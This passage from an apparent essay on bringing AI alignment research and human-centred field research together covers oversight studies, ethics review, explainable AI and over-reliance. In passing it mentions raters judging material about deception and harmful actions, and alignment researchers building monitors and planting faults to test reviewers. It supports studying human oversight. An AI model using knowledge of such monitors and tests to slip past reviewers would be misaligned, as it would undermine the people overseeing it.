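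Suppose a company claims that staff can oversee its agent, and reports that 20 people recruited online found the warnings "clear". Their answers wouldn't show whether anyone had caught a fault. A reviewer could ask the company to state, before running such a study, which result would make it withdraw the claim. If no answer from the participants could do so, the study doesn't test the claim.

The conclusions of Shi and colleagues' study depend on what the raters got right and wrong, so it isn't human-washing, but it does show how researchers can neglect the people they study. The researchers acknowledge that they showed raters material about deception and harmful actions without an ethics review, content warnings or an explicit consent procedure. Some of Bo's interviewees said that companies and nonprofits often have no ethics board to ask. One nonprofit manager gets around this by funding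 students at universities, which have ethics boards.

### Joining the fields or keeping them apart

Explainable AI is a good argument for joining the two fields. Researchers built tools to show how a model reached its answer, assuming this would help people work with it. Bo and colleagues recount that later experiments found explanations could make people rely on the model too much. Studying users earlier might have saved some of that effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate fields reinvent each other's ideas and neglect problems that fall between them. When the fields merely coexist, one can also appear to take up the other's concerns without changing what it does.

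They also take the case for separation seriously. Two communities that work independently can try different approaches, and a forced merger could dilute both. Researchers who stay out of each other's disputes may find it easier to concentrate and protect their funding from political fights.

They prefer to bring the fields together on particular problems, without requiring them to share a community or a philosophy. That seems right for problems such as reviewers' attention, where alignment researchers can build the monitor and plant the faults, and field researchers know how a week of working through a queue affects people. This approach works less well for deciding which problems deserve study. A field researcher from Douglas County could help test how people treat a middling warning and still argue that the county shouldn't score families at all, but she might find that harder to say if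 an alignment fund paid her salary.
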